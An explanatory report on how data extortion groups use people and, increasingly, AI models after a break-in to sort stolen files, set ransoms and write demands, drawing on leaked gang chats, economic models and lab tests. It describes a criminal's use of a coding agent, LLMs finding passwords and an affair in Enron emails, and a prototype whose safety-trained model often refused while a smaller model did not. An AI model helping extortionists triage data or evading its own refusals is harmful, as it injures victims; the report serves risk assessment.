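# How criminals use AI after a break-in to sort stolen data, set ransoms and write extortion messages

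## How data extortion works after the break-in

Data extortion is a crime in which someone copies an organisation's files and demands money not to publish or sell them. It grew out of ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can open them without a key, which the attacker offers to sell. The first public leak site, a website where criminals name their victims and post stolen files, appeared in 2019. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 80 ransomware groups had since set one up. Criminals who encrypt a victim's systems and also threaten to publish its files are practising double extortion, while data extortion in the strict sense involves no encryption.

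An extortionist earns nothing from a break-in alone. He still has to sort the stolen data, set a ransom and deal with the victim. These tasks make up most of his post-compromise work, the security term for everything an intruder does with access he already has. Until recently people did all of this work, but large language models (LLMs), AI models that read and write text, including code, can now do some of it. In 2025 a criminal did much of it with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. An agent is a language model that runs tools and commands in a loop to carry out a task.

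People who assess the dangers of AI models try to estimate uplift, which is how much better, faster or more cheaply an attacker can work with AI than without it. They mostly test how well a model can break in. They give it capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which are security puzzles solved by recovering a hidden string, or put it on a cyber range, a simulated network where they can run and score a multi-step attack. If AI helps extortionists more after the break-in than during it, these assessments may miss where it helps them most.

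### From a stolen password to a countdown

Most of what outsiders know about how criminals do this work without AI comes from their leaked chats. In February 2022, a Ukrainian researcher published the chats of Conti, then the most profitable ransomware group. Three years later, an unknown person leaked about 200,000 messages from Black Basta, a group that former Conti members founded.

The running example here is an intrusion from the Black Basta chats, which the threat-intelligence firm Kela reconstructed and SecurityWeek summarised in *Black Basta Leak Offers Glimpse Into Group's Inner Workings*. Kela deduced that in March 2023, password-stealing malware took a technical-support employee's login, which gave access to a Brazilian company's network. On 16 October, someone posted a link to the company's login page in the group's chat, with the username and password. The attackers then took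 two days to take over the network, copy data out of it (exfiltration) and encrypt what was left. By 7 November they had prepared an entry on their leak site, possibly still hidden from the public. Three days later the entry was public, with a timer giving the company nine days before the group would publish the full data.

The intrusion took two days and the extortion more than three weeks. The group may have spent those weeks reading files, or it may have been waiting for an answer. SecurityWeek reports no payment, so information about payments has to come from other victims' cases.

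### Who read the files

Data triage means sorting stolen files to find those that are valuable, damaging or saleable. At Black Basta, a member with the alias "tinker" did this work as the group's "data analyst", according to *Inside BlackBasta* (2025), a study of the group's chats by the threat-intelligence company Analyst1. He researched victims, searched their files for the most sensitive material and then negotiated with them, as he had done at Conti. He probably received a salary plus 1% of each ransom. His boss, "gg", made the final decision on the ransom amount and told him in March 2024 to go through a victim's finances and put the documents into the negotiation chat.

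Conti spread the work among more people. In the chats, Gray and colleagues found one manager's budget of $146,294 a month for about 80 people. Four of them formed an open-source intelligence team, which researched public and commercial sources and cost $9,000.

The evidence is less direct for LockBit, another large ransomware group. In *Inside LockBit*, Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) studied a database that somebody stole from the group and published in May 2025. In several negotiations, LockBit's negotiators pointed victims to their own insurance contracts, and once they cited a victim's bank statements and balance. They almost certainly searched the stolen files for these documents, but the negotiations don't show how often they searched and found nothing.

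Some criminals looked beyond bank statements for evidence of wrongdoing. Sophos' *Turning the screws* reproduces a criminal forum advertisement seeking someone who can find violations, improper spending and dealings with sanctioned companies, though the security company could not firmly tie it to ransomware. A group called WereWolves claimed to carry out legal and commercial assessments of stolen data. Another forum user, giving advice on finding inconsistencies in tax reports, pointed out that this kind of work takes expertise.

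### Why reading was slow

Attackers have usually copied whole databases and file stores with automated scripts. RUSI, a British security think tank, explains in *Beyond the Hype* that this left them with masses of unstructured data which they lacked the people, the knowledge and often the English to review. Much of what they steal is useless. In Ransom-ISAC's *Ransomware leak collection analysis*, researchers who study published leaks describe operating-system files and application caches that take up space and reveal almost nothing. Even these professionals used to spend days searching, cleaning and sampling to work through more than a terabyte, and a gang member reading in a second language was probably no faster.

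Stolen databases are harder to read than documents. They often come as backups or exports, which the thief must load into suitable software before he can open them. A database may have hundreds of tables with abbreviated names. A customer's name may sit in one table and her bank account in another, connected only by a shared code number, called a key, and some columns may hold scrambled values. The company's engineers know how the tables connect, but the thief has to work it out while the victim is still talking to him. GuidePoint Security's *Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) assesses that, without AI, making sense of one victim's complex production database would have taken deep inside knowledge or a long stretch of undivided human attention.

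Two measures from information retrieval describe how well a person or machine does this sorting. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that are flagged. Suppose the stolen data contains 200 damaging files, and the sorter flags 100 files, of which 60 are damaging. Precision is 60% and recall is 30%. Recall that low is often good enough for an extortionist, because a single insurance policy or folder of medical records may be enough to threaten the victim with, but it is too low for someone who wants to sell the whole collection in usable form.

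Because going through stolen data took so much labour, most groups did not try to get full value from each haul. They targeted many victims and accepted that only a fraction would pay, according to RUSI's *New criminal service plans to monetize data stolen by ransomware gangs*, which quotes the institute's researcher Jamie MacColl. *Inside Black Basta* (2025), from the health sector's threat-sharing body Health-ISAC, found that Black Basta preferred high-revenue companies to a larger number of random ones. A group with fewer and richer victims can more easily pay someone to read the stolen data. Cl0p, by contrast, took data on over a thousand victims at once by exploiting a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, and RUSI saw signs that the group struggled to manage them all.

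### Setting the sum

Ransom pricing means choosing how much to demand from a particular victim. Extortionists would like to know the victim's willingness to pay, which is the most it would pay to avoid the threatened harm. They cannot observe this, so groups started from information they could look up.

ZoomInfo and Crunchbase are commercial databases of company information. In October 2021 a junior Conti member told his manager that the group urgently needed subscriptions to both because they supplied earnings estimates, contact details for executives and board members, and the amount of insurance a company carried. Krebs on Security (2022), a cybercrime news site, found the request in Conti's chats. *Conti and Hive ransomware operations* (2022), a study of chats with victims, found that Conti and a rival group, Hive, typically asked for about 1% of a victim's annual revenue and would usually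 accept less than their first demand. Black Basta aimed for 1 to 3%. According to TechRadar's *Top ransomware gang's internal chat logs leaked online*, the news outlet BleepingComputer counted 367 different ZoomInfo links in the Black Basta leak.

Revenue is only a rough guide to what a victim can pay, and the criminals knew this. Analyst1 describes a Canadian property company with revenue of about $103 million. At 1 to 3% of revenue, the opening demand would have been about $1 million to $3 million. After negotiation the company offered $400,000, and tinker, who had studied its finances, argued for accepting. He explained to his boss that a year's revenue often includes the full value of contracts that run for several years, so a high figure need not mean much available cash. He thought a company of that size could raise about $500,000 at most, including loans, and Gg wanted that amount.

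If tinker was right, the revenue rule produced a demand at least two and perhaps six times what this victim could pay. He may have been wrong, or the company may have convinced him that it was poorer than it was. Black Basta also opened high on purpose, to leave room for discounts. Still, the case shows that an hour spent on the victim's accounts could give the group a reason to settle at a price the victim could pay, or to hold out for a little more.

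Stolen insurance papers were also useful in ransom talks. During talks with an American distributor of powersports equipment, an outside negotiator on friendly terms with Conti told the group that the company's board would go no higher than $1 million. He asked the group to search the stolen documents for insurance and bank statements that he could use to bargain. Krebs on Security adds that Conti had mixed feelings about insured victims, because insurers seemed to keep it from charging astronomical sums, but insured companies usually paid without much fuss.

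### First message and negotiation

An extortion message is a ransom note, a negotiation reply or a public statement meant to make the victim pay. The first message generally tells the victim what has happened and where to reply. Criminals can write it without reading much of the stolen data. In January 2022, Conti told one company that it had copied more than 180 gigabytes and named some of the sources, including human resources, accounting and corporate debt. Anyone could have compiled that list from folder names without opening a file.

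Later messages were harder to write. When one victim said it could not afford the ransom, Black Basta replied by adding up the victim's year-end cash flow and the emergency funding it might still find, a $1.2 million total that someone had to understand the accounts to calculate.

Who negotiated with victims depended on how the group was organised. Many groups run ransomware as a service, in which a core team builds the software and maintains the leak site, while affiliates break in and take most of the ransom. Gray and colleagues note that affiliates usually negotiate too. Conti also had specialists, including deal closers and people who trained negotiators, according to Dark Reading's *What the Conti Ransomware Group Data Leak Tells Us*. One member claimed to know a journalist who would help frighten victims for 5% of the payout. Black Basta paid callers about $5 for each phone conversation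 in which they pressured a victim's staff. Larger victims often hired professional negotiators.

Much of what LockBit's attackers wrote to their victims was routine. Castaño and colleagues took the attackers' messages from 51 negotiations, used a clustering algorithm to group them by meaning, had a language model label the groups and checked the labels by hand. Of the ten most common topics, four were about decryption, such as the free test of the key or instructions for using it, and two were about the price. Only one consisted of threats to lose or publish data. The sample is small and comes from a single group. That group still encrypted its victims' systems, which is the most likely reason so many of the messages were about the key.

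### Payment, publication or resale

The payment rate is the share of victims in a given sample who pay. LockBit victims who paid sent the money to a Bitcoin address given in the chat. For 16 of the 19 such addresses that received funds, the group soon moved 19 to 20% of the money to an address of its own. The rest presumably went to the affiliate. Conti's most common cut was also 20%.

When victims stalled or did not answer, Black Basta sent them a preview of their leak-site entry, then published the company's name, and finally published the files. Black Basta removed the names of victims who paid from the site, but payment did not guarantee that the data would be deleted. When Britain's National Crime Agency broke into the systems of another group, LockBit, in 2024, it found that LockBit had never deleted the data of victims who had paid.

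Criminals can also sell the data they hoard. Black Basta offered its stolen files to anyone interested, and in March 2026 a marketplace called Leak Bazaar opened with a promise to sort such data for sale. In an advertisement examined in *Leak Bazaar*, a report by the security company Flare, the seller wrote that algorithms and machine learning are not enough and that staff analysts check the material before it is listed. An advertisement is weak evidence of what a service does, but the seller had little reason to invent this limit because he had an interest in sounding advanced.

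### From the lock to the data

Encrypting victims' files has become less effective as leverage because more victims can restore their systems from backups. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Google's threat-intelligence group, cites figures from the security team Unit 42 showing that 11% of victims did so in 2022, around 28% in 2023 and nearly half in 2024. Backups don't protect a company against a threat to publish its stolen data.

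To encrypt a victim's network, a group must also write and maintain the software, manage the keys and risk setting off alarms. GuidePoint Security lists these among the reasons for the shift away from encryption. FulcrumSec, a group active since September 2025, had claimed 21 victims by mid-2026, and GuidePoint had not observed it deploying any ransomware.

Shutting down a victim's systems also attracts attention. In May 2024 Black Basta encrypted the systems of Ascension, a large American hospital chain, and soon feared that a patient might die and that the authorities would treat the attack as terrorism. Tinker proposed handing over the decryption key for free and demanding a ransom for the data alone, apparently of about $100 million. The group did hand over the key. It seems to have received no ransom and deleted the data, judging by messages that gg posted.

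It is harder to establish how far the shift has gone. In the ransomware cases that Google's incident responders handled, the share with suspected data theft rose from 57% in 2024 to 77% in 2025. This figure measures double extortion, because Sadayappan and colleagues excluded cases of data theft without encryption. They report only that such cases increased in their investigations as traditional ransomware declined, and that some ransomware services now offer affiliates a version without encryption. GuidePoint also describes data extortion as "slowly gaining ground".

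An extortionist who gives up encryption and relies on threatening to publish stolen files needs to know what is in them. Encryption stops a factory even if the attacker has not opened a single file, and the victim can work out what each idle day costs. The value of a threat to publish depends on the harm publication would do, which depends on what the files contain, whom they concern and which laws protect them. Such threats also used to bring in less money. Conti's victims paid full price for a decryption key, while many who did not need one paid a smaller fee to keep their files off the leak site, according to Synack's *Inside the Conti leaks rattling the cybercrime underground*. To charge more without encryption, a group has to show the victim that it knows what it has taken.

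## What economic theory says about sorting data and setting ransoms

An extortionist needs time to read a victim's files and work out a price, and this pays off only if it adds more to the ransom than it costs. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula for the value of an attack made for money:

value = (profit per exploit × number impacted) − cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit

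A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a way of using it to break in. The cost of breaking in is subtracted once. The work after the break-in affects the profit per exploit, because an attacker who spends less on turning access into money keeps more of what each victim pays. Making stolen data cheaper to sort therefore makes an attack more valuable, even if breaking in gets no easier.

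### Many victims or tailored attacks

The formula helps explain why most attacks on ordinary computer users look alike. Exploits are expensive to develop, so an attacker needs many victims to recover the cost. Studying each victim would take too much work, so he does the same thing to all of them, usually encrypting their files, because almost everyone wants their files back. Other attackers put all their effort into one rich target, such as a bank. Hardly anyone could tailor attacks to many victims, because people had to do the tailoring by hand.

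Carlini and colleagues argue that LLMs may remove this choice. Suppose, using invented amounts, that studying a victim's files adds $100 to the average ransom. If a person does this work for $500, the attacker loses $400 per victim, but if a model does it for $5, he gains $95 on every victim. The researchers also had models search old emails from the energy company Enron for blackmail material. In May 2025 they still found some of their attacks too expensive to run widely, though they expected models to get cheaper.

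The argument applies most directly to criminals who infect thousands of home computers and never read anything on them. It fits Black Basta less well, because the group already chose rich victims and had a data analyst study them. A model would mainly help a group like that give more victims the same attention.

The researchers also assume that attackers can exchange time for money, an assumption they call simplistic. A gang with plenty of money may still be unable to find an accountant who reads Portuguese and will work for criminals. In that case, an AI model that can do the accountant's work is worth more to the gang than the wage it saves.

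### When staff time is the limit

The money a group takes in depends on three numbers:

revenue = victims × payment rate × mean payment

Suppose a group extorts 100 victims a year and 20% of them pay an average of $300,000, for a total of $6 million. If better evidence or better-chosen ransoms raise the payment rate to 25%, the group takes in $7.5 million, the same amount it would get by extorting 125 victims at the original rate.

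Now suppose the group's staff can read files and negotiate for only 100 victims a year. If the group breaks into 125 companies, its staff can't handle 25 of them, and revenue stays at $6 million. Raising the payment rate to 25% would still increase revenue to $7.5 million. A tool that let the same staff handle all 125 victims would do the same, since each extra victim handled brings in $60,000 on average. AI that helped only with breaking in would add no revenue. If the staff are instead waiting for victims, faster reading saves the group some wages, but only more break-ins bring in more ransoms.

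Real groups are more flexible than this. A group with more victims than it can handle may drop the poorest ones, sell its access to other criminals or send everyone the same demand. Handling victims still costs money, though. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) write in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* that negotiating takes time and expertise and keeps attackers from exploiting other victims. They expect a rational attacker to set a low, fixed ransom when a victim is unlikely to pay enough to make negotiating worthwhile. If a model could negotiate at little expense, smaller victims would also be worth negotiating with.

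### One price for everybody

Economists treat an extortionist as a monopolist because nobody else can sell the victim the key to its files or silence about the stolen data. *An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright, 2020) applies the standard theory of monopoly pricing to ransomware. If the attacker knows how willingness to pay varies among victims, but not what any one victim would pay, his best policy is to charge everyone the same ransom.

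To estimate that price, they surveyed 149 people at a British university, mostly students, about losing all the files on their computers. People tend to understate what they would pay, so the researchers instead used answers about how much compensation people would want. The most profitable ransom was about £950. Only about 10% of victims would pay it, which gives £99 per victim attacked. At £150, more than 40% would pay, but the attacker would get only about £60 per victim. The exact price depends on the method, and was £1,500 when the answers weren't smoothed. The general conclusion that a group may have set its price well even if most of its victims refuse to pay is more reliable.

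Criminals can find such a price by trial and error, without a survey. In an example from the same paper, 40% of victims pay a ransom of $300 and 35% pay $350. The higher ransom raises revenue per victim from $120 to $122.50, so the attacker should keep raising the price. This method requires many similar victims, but the attacker doesn't have to read their data.

A single ransom of £950 still earns criminals less than they could get, because victims who would have paid £100 pay nothing and those who would have paid £2,000 pay only £950. Price discrimination means charging people different prices according to what they would pay. In its perfect form, every victim gets a demand just below its own limit. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues thought in 2020 that criminals were far from this, but found them using cruder forms. The ransomware GandCrab adjusted its demand to the types of file and the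 size of the database on a machine. Criminals using another program, Shade, spied on victims' finances before choosing a sum. The researchers called spying a poor method because it took a lot of time and did not scale easily. That objection is weaker if an AI model can examine the finances instead.

### What an estimate is worth

Criminals could earn more if they knew how much each victim would pay. Suppose that of 100 victims, 50 would pay up to $100,000 and 50 would pay up to $500,000. If the criminals cannot tell them apart, they earn the most by asking everyone for one of these two sums. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) proves this for two groups of victims. Any sum in between loses the poorer group without taking all it could from the richer one. Asking everyone for $100,000 brings in $100,000 per victim, while asking for $500,000 brings in an average of $250,000 because half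 of them pay. If the criminals knew each victim's limit, they would charge exactly that and average $300,000.

Perfect knowledge is therefore worth $50,000 per victim. If the group instead has an estimate that is right 80% of the time for both kinds of victim, it labels 50 victims as rich, and 40 of them are. Those 40 pay $500,000 each, or $20 million in all. It labels the other 50 as poor, but 10 of those are rich. If the group asks these 50 for $100,000 each, all of them pay, which makes $5 million. If it asks them for $500,000 each, only the 10 rich ones pay, which also makes $5 million. Either way the total is $25 million, which the group could have made without the estimate by asking everyone for $500,000.

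With an estimate that is right 90% of the time, 45 victims pay $500,000 and 50 pay $100,000. That comes to $27.5 million, or $275,000 per victim.

| What the group knows | Victims who pay | Mean payment | Revenue per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individual victims | 50% | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| An estimate right 80% of the time | 90% | about $278,000 | $250,000 |
| An estimate right 90% of the time | 95% | about $289,000 | $275,000 |
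| Each victim's exact limit | 100% | $300,000 | $300,000 |

If the group acts on the 80% estimate, its payment rate rises from 50% to 90% but its revenue stays the same. A higher payment rate is therefore weak evidence that a group has become better at extortion, and a lower mean payment is weak evidence that it has become worse.

Carlini and colleagues argue that criminals can tolerate unreliable models because if 10% of exploits fail when a model makes something up, the attack is worth 10% less. That is reasonable for finding flaws or documents, but errors can matter more in pricing. For the group in the example, a 10% error rate in pricing costs only about 8% of the revenue it would earn with perfect knowledge, but removes half the benefit of having an estimate. A 20% error rate removes all of that benefit.

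A rough guess at what a victim can afford may be worth little, and such guesses can be less accurate than they seem. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) reported that women would pay more than men on average to recover their files, £326 against £233. In the 2020 survey men would pay more, £119 against £84, though the difference could have been chance. A criminal who charged women more because of the 2017 result would have set the higher ransom for the group that was willing to pay less in the 2020 survey.

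Rough estimates are worth more when no single price is clearly best. Suppose only 20 of the 100 victims would pay $500,000. Asking everyone for $500,000 then brings in $10 million, the same as asking everyone for $100,000. An estimate that is right 80% of the time labels 16 rich victims and 16 poor ones as rich. The group collects $8 million from the 16 rich victims and $6.8 million from the 68 victims labeled poor. That is 48% more than either single price brings in, though the same estimate added nothing in the earlier example. Whether AI-assisted pricing raises revenue therefore depends on the mix of victims as well as the model's accuracy.

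### Ability to pay and willingness to pay

Bank statements and revenue figures show what a victim could pay, but a victim who can pay may still refuse. In the model of Hernandez-Castro and colleagues, willingness to pay depends on available cash, but also on the importance of the files, recent backups, trust that the criminals will keep their word, and distaste for giving them money. Someone who values her files at $1,000 but has a backup may be willing to pay nothing, while someone who values hers at $500 and has no backup may be willing to pay the full $500.

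Data from real attacks support this. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues studied attacks on companies from 2019 to 2022, using records from the Dutch police and an incident-response firm, which helps companies recover from attacks. Of 430 victims, 121 paid. The average payment was €431,002 and the median was €35,000, so a few victims paid far more than the rest. The payment rate was 21% among cases known only to the police and 52% among cases known only to the firm.

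For 382 of these attacks, the researchers estimated separately what affected whether victims paid and how much they paid. Victims who could fully restore their files from backups were much less likely to pay, but when they did pay, backups made no clear difference to the amount. Revenue, insurance and data theft showed no clear effect on whether a victim paid, but all three were associated with larger payments. Insured victims paid about 2.8 times as much as uninsured ones. Victims whose data the attackers had copied paid 4.4 times as much as other victims according to the regression coefficient, though the abstract gives 5.5.

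Revenue affected payments less than criminals' pricing rules imply. The paper's text reports that payments rose by 0.12% for each 1% of extra revenue, but that figure appears to come from the half of the model that estimates whether victims pay. The coefficient for the size of payments is 0.39. For a company with twice the revenue of another, the lower figure implies a payment about 9% larger, and the higher figure implies one about 31% larger. A demand fixed at 1% of revenue, Conti's usual starting point, would be twice as large. On these figures, a group that prices by revenue alone asks its biggest victims for too much or its smallest ones for too little.

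These results do not prove that reading the files would have produced better prices, because the researchers could see that attackers had copied data but not whether anyone had read it. Attackers may also have stolen data mainly from victims who were going to pay more anyway. The results do suggest that a victim's accounts may help a group choose a sum, but whether the victim pays at all seems to depend more on factors such as backups, which the accounts do not show.

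### Proving what was stolen

When an attacker threatens to publish stolen data, each side lacks information the other has. The victim often cannot tell whether any data left its network, because the attacker deleted the logs or its monitoring failed. The attacker often has the files but does not know what they are worth, because they are slow to read and perhaps only an insider would know which are sensitive. *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware* (Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright, 2023) uses game theory to model both gaps.

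In the game, a victim who is sure that the attacker has its data will pay anything below

T + V − L

where T is the damage to its reputation if the data comes out, V is the extra cost of recovering without the decryption key, and L is the legal, moral and psychological cost of paying a criminal. T is high for victims with sensitive data and low for the others. A victim who believes that nothing was taken leaves out T and pays at most V − L.

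In one of their numerical examples, T is 4 or 2, V is 3 and L is 1, in arbitrary units of money. The attacker can get up to 6 from a victim with sensitive data and up to 4 from one without. Like the group above with two kinds of victim, he can ask for 6 and lose the victims without sensitive data, or ask for 4 and undercharge the others. Not knowing which kind of victim he has costs him at most 18% of his expected earnings. In two other examples, he loses up to 23% and 20%. The loss is largest when the mix of victims makes the two prices equally profitable, and close to zero when nearly all victims are alike.

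The formula can also describe data extortion without encryption, where V is zero because the attacker has no key to sell. With the other numbers unchanged, the most a victim would pay falls from 6 to 3 if its data is sensitive and from 4 to 1 if it is not. The attacker earns much less, but its worst-case loss from not knowing what the data is worth rises from 18% to about 43%. The model therefore supports the idea that triage matters more to extortionists who give up encryption, at least as a share of what they could earn.

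Attackers with no key to sell also need to prove the theft. A victim who doubts it has no reason to pay, since V − L is now below zero. Attackers usually offer a list of the stolen files or a few samples. An attacker who took nothing can try to fake this proof, but faking it costs more than providing the real thing. If faking is expensive enough, only real thieves offer proof and victims can believe them. In the example with encryption, a real thief then asks for 4 and a bluffer for 2. If faking is cheap, everyone offers proof, victims give it less weight, and both kinds of attacker ask for 3. Bluffers then earn a little more, but real thieves lose more than bluffers gain, and attackers' average earnings fall from 2.95 to 2.5.

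Meurs and colleagues report that their earlier model, in *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (2023), suggested that attackers can probably fake a theft easily in practice, and so claim to have data whether or not they do. A real thief therefore needs proof that a bluffer could not produce. He would probably have to read the files to choose it, and an AI model could reduce that work. Releasing a sample is also risky for him, because it helps the victim work out what he has, and a dull sample may reassure the victim. The researchers advise victims not to reveal how much their data matters, because an attacker who learns this can raise the ransom.

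### Bargaining, reputation, insurance and law

In the double-extortion game, the attacker names a sum and the game ends when the victim accepts or refuses. Real victims haggle, but *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang et al., 2025) identifies only three earlier published studies that modelled ransomware negotiation as a bargaining game. With haggling, a pricing mistake loses the group less money than in the example above, because it can ask a poor victim for $500,000 and come down to $100,000 later. But haggling also lets rich victims claim to be poor, so the group needs a way to check their claims, such as bank statements in the stolen data.

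*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* draws on 481 incidents, largely the same ones as *Ransomware Economics*, and on 237 published negotiations. Victims who faced high demands followed by discounts paid more often than those who faced low, fixed demands. The higher demands did not necessarily cause the payments, because attackers negotiate with victims they think worth the effort, and victims who expect to pay are more likely to keep talking. Among the published negotiations, larger opening demands were associated with lower odds of payment once the researchers controlled for the number of messages and the size of the discount.

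The number of messages was the best predictor of payment. None of the 43 victims whose negotiations ended within ten messages paid, compared with about 45% of those who exchanged more than 100. A model that can keep many long conversations going would be valuable if those conversations persuade victims to pay, but it would do little more than save labour if they only reflect an intention to pay. In the incident data, negotiations that lasted more days were less likely to end in payment, which is some reason for caution. The two results can both be true, since a victim can stall for days without exchanging many messages.

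The double-extortion game also assumes that a paid attacker keeps his word. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) treats his reliability as a key feature of any negotiation, since a victim will pay less if it doubts that it will get its data back. A victim can test a decryption key but cannot check that a thief has deleted every copy of its files. In the game, the victim with sensitive data and no encryption would pay up to 3. If it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the data will come out anyway, payment prevents only three quarters of the damage on average, and its limit falls to 2. Better triage does not reduce this doubt, and the discovery that LockBit kept the data of victims who had paid must have deepened it.

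These models have no separate term for insurance, though it can affect both the money a victim has available and the harm it suffers by refusing. Meurs and colleagues suggest that insured victims were no more likely to pay because many policies also cover income lost while systems are down, so an insured company can afford to hold out. Attackers gave insured victims smaller discounts, perhaps because they had found the policies, or perhaps because companies that depend heavily on their computers both buy more insurance and have more to lose.

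The law appears only in L, as a cost of paying, but it also affects T. Stolen customer records give the thief more leverage where a leak would bring fines and lawsuits. A company that must report the theft to a regulator and its customers whether or not it pays has less left to protect by paying. Sanctions and bans on payment raise L. If L is greater than the harm the victim could avoid by paying, the victim would pay nothing, however well the attacker has read its files.

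## Laboratory tests of models that find sensitive data and write demands

Researchers can measure how cheaply and accurately AI sorts a company's files by testing it on a large collection of real documents that is already public. Carlini and colleagues used the emails of Enron, which collapsed in 2001. The collection holds about half a million messages that 150 employees sent or received.

### Passwords in half a million emails

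The researchers began with passwords, credit card numbers and Social Security numbers, which software can often recognise from their form or from nearby words. They compared an LLM with a conventional Google tool that companies use to find confidential data before it leaks. The Google tool found just over 300 passwords with a precision just under 70%, while the LLM found more than 600 with a precision above 95%.

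Searching the whole collection cost about $1.50 with the conventional tool and $60 to $100 with the most cost-efficient LLMs. A thief would gain from paying more only if the extra passwords were worth more than the extra cost:

break-even value per password = extra cost of the LLM ÷ extra passwords it finds

On these rounded figures, the LLM found 300 more passwords than the conventional tool for an extra $58.50 to $98.50, or 20 to 33 cents each. Carlini and colleagues give a somewhat higher break-even value of 40 cents per password. Their break-even value for credit card numbers is $4.48 each, which implies that the LLM found only about 13 to 22 more of them.

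Both values leave out the cost of having a person remove the false positives. This favours the conventional tool, because almost a third of the passwords it flagged were wrong. But the calculation also counts every password, including any that no longer work, so a thief would have to include the worthless ones when averaging what a password is worth. The researchers also warn against reading much into the exact counts, since people emailed passwords far more often in Enron's day than they do now.

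GPT-4o-mini, one of the two cheap models, cost less than a hundredth of what the original GPT-4 had cost at launch, and it was better at finding passwords. Newer models have since replaced every model in these tests, so the results show what AI could do by early 2025.

### Secrets that take reading

Affairs and frauds can't be found by matching a pattern, so the researchers divided the emails into 150 overlapping collections, one for each employee. They gave each collection to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and asked it to describe everyone the employee was writing to. For one trader, the model correctly identified one woman as his wife and another as a colleague he was having an affair with. The clues were spread over many emails. He discussed groceries and errands with his wife, and flirted with the colleague and arranged to meet her in secret.

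Only this model could reliably find the affair, and running it on all half a million emails would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 per employee. A person spending ten seconds on each email would need more than nine hours to get through one employee's share of about 3,300. The model was therefore already cheap for a gang with one rich victim, but too expensive for someone with thousands of infected home computers, most of which hold nothing worth $20 to a blackmailer.

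Finding one affair shows that a model can find such a secret, but is little evidence of how often it will. Nobody can calculate recall, the share of secrets the model found, without a complete list of the secrets in Enron's emails. The emails have also been public for more than twenty years, so the model's training data may have included them or articles about them, whereas it would not have included a new victim's files.

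Evidence of business wrongdoing is more useful for putting pressure on a company than evidence of an affair, which gives a blackmailer power over one person. Carlini and colleagues gave a Google model 680 recordings of Enron's calls and meetings, about 23 hours in all. The model picked out three that clearly incriminated the company, including one in which a caller asked plant staff to invent a reason for an outage. The search cost at most $15. Criminals on the forum that Sophos studied were looking to hire a person for this kind of work.

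The LLM also found passwords more consistently across languages than a conventional tool did. The researchers translated 1,000 Enron documents, half of which contained passwords, into other languages. The conventional tool found 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, less than a tenth of its English total. The LLM's count varied by no more than 6% from one language to another, which would help a gang that reads little of its victims' language.

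The gap was almost as wide for scanned documents. Carlini and colleagues searched 83,741 scanned pages about the assassination of President Kennedy, which the US government released in March 2025. An LLM found 708 genuine Social Security numbers and 59 false ones, although it refused to process 1,067 pages. The conventional method, which converts each image to text before searching it, found 142. In a smaller test on 540 photos from one researcher's phone, models worked out his relatives' names, birth dates and addresses and found medical information on a scanned invoice.

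### A ransomware prototype with planted files

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) at New York University went beyond searching and tested a whole attack. Once running on a machine, their prototype used an LLM to examine it, pick out sensitive files, attack them and write a ransom note. They tested the prototype in isolation on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, using two OpenAI models that anyone can download. In each run the machine held 200 to 500 files, including ten sensitive ones the researchers had planted.

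The smaller model found 63% of the planted files on average and the larger one 69%. The larger model found 83% on the personal computer and 78% on the server, but only 48% on the controller. Raz and colleagues suggest that the controller's files were harder to pick out because they mattered for running machinery but were not obviously private.

These figures measure recall, although the researchers call them accuracy. They do not report how many harmless files the models flagged, and a model that flagged every file would have scored 100%. They also report that the larger model succeeded at choosing its targets in 90 to 100% of runs, and define success as finding all ten planted files. This is hard to reconcile with the averages, because a model that found all ten files that often would have had a recall far above 69%. The lower figures are therefore safer to use.

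The more capable model was often less useful to an attacker because it frequently refused to extract the contents of files it had just identified as sensitive. It succeeded in 10 to 40% of runs, depending on the machine, while the smaller, less capable model succeeded in 90 to 100%. Safety training therefore made a difference in this test, but an attacker could have avoided most of the refusals by using the smaller model.

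Raz and colleagues judged the ransom notes only by reading them, without comparing them with notes written by criminals or asking anyone to rate them. They report that every run produced a successful note, and that most notes named the victim's files and explained why they mattered. In the one run they describe closely, the model had refused to extract the files' contents and the note was not personalised, which weakens their claim that the notes were consistently personalised. They also left negotiation and payment out of the prototype, so they could not test whether any note would make a victim pay.

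A complete run would have cost about $0.70 at the prices OpenAI then charged for GPT-5. Raz and colleagues conclude that criminals could profit from victims who used to be too small to be worth attacking. That may be right, but the $0.70 is for a machine with a few hundred files, and a company can have hundreds of thousands of files stolen.

### Why planted files flatter a model

In the prototype's tests, between 2% and 5% of the files were sensitive. Suppose that a real haul contains 700,000 files and that 1% of them, or 7,000, are relevant to the extortionist. A model with 65% recall finds 4,550 of these. Suppose also that its false-positive rate, the share of irrelevant files that it flags by mistake, is 5%. That sounds low, but there are 693,000 irrelevant files, so the model wrongly flags 34,650 of them. Its precision is

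4,550 ÷ (4,550 + 34,650) = about 12%

The same model would have looked much better in a test with planted files. In the table, recall stays at 65% while the collection or the false-positive rate changes.

| Files | Relevant files | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 5% | 41% |
| 500 | 10 | 5% | 21% |
| 700,000 | 7,000 | 5% | 12% |
| 700,000 | 7,000 | 0.5% | 57% |
| 700,000 | 700 | 5% | 1% |

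Planted files are also easier to recognise than many real ones. Those on the NYU personal computer had names that made clear they were a tax return or a list of family members' Social Security numbers, but a company's most damaging document may be an unnamed scan or one paragraph in a long email. Real file stores also contain many files that look valuable but are not, such as blank forms, old drafts and insurance policies that expired years ago.

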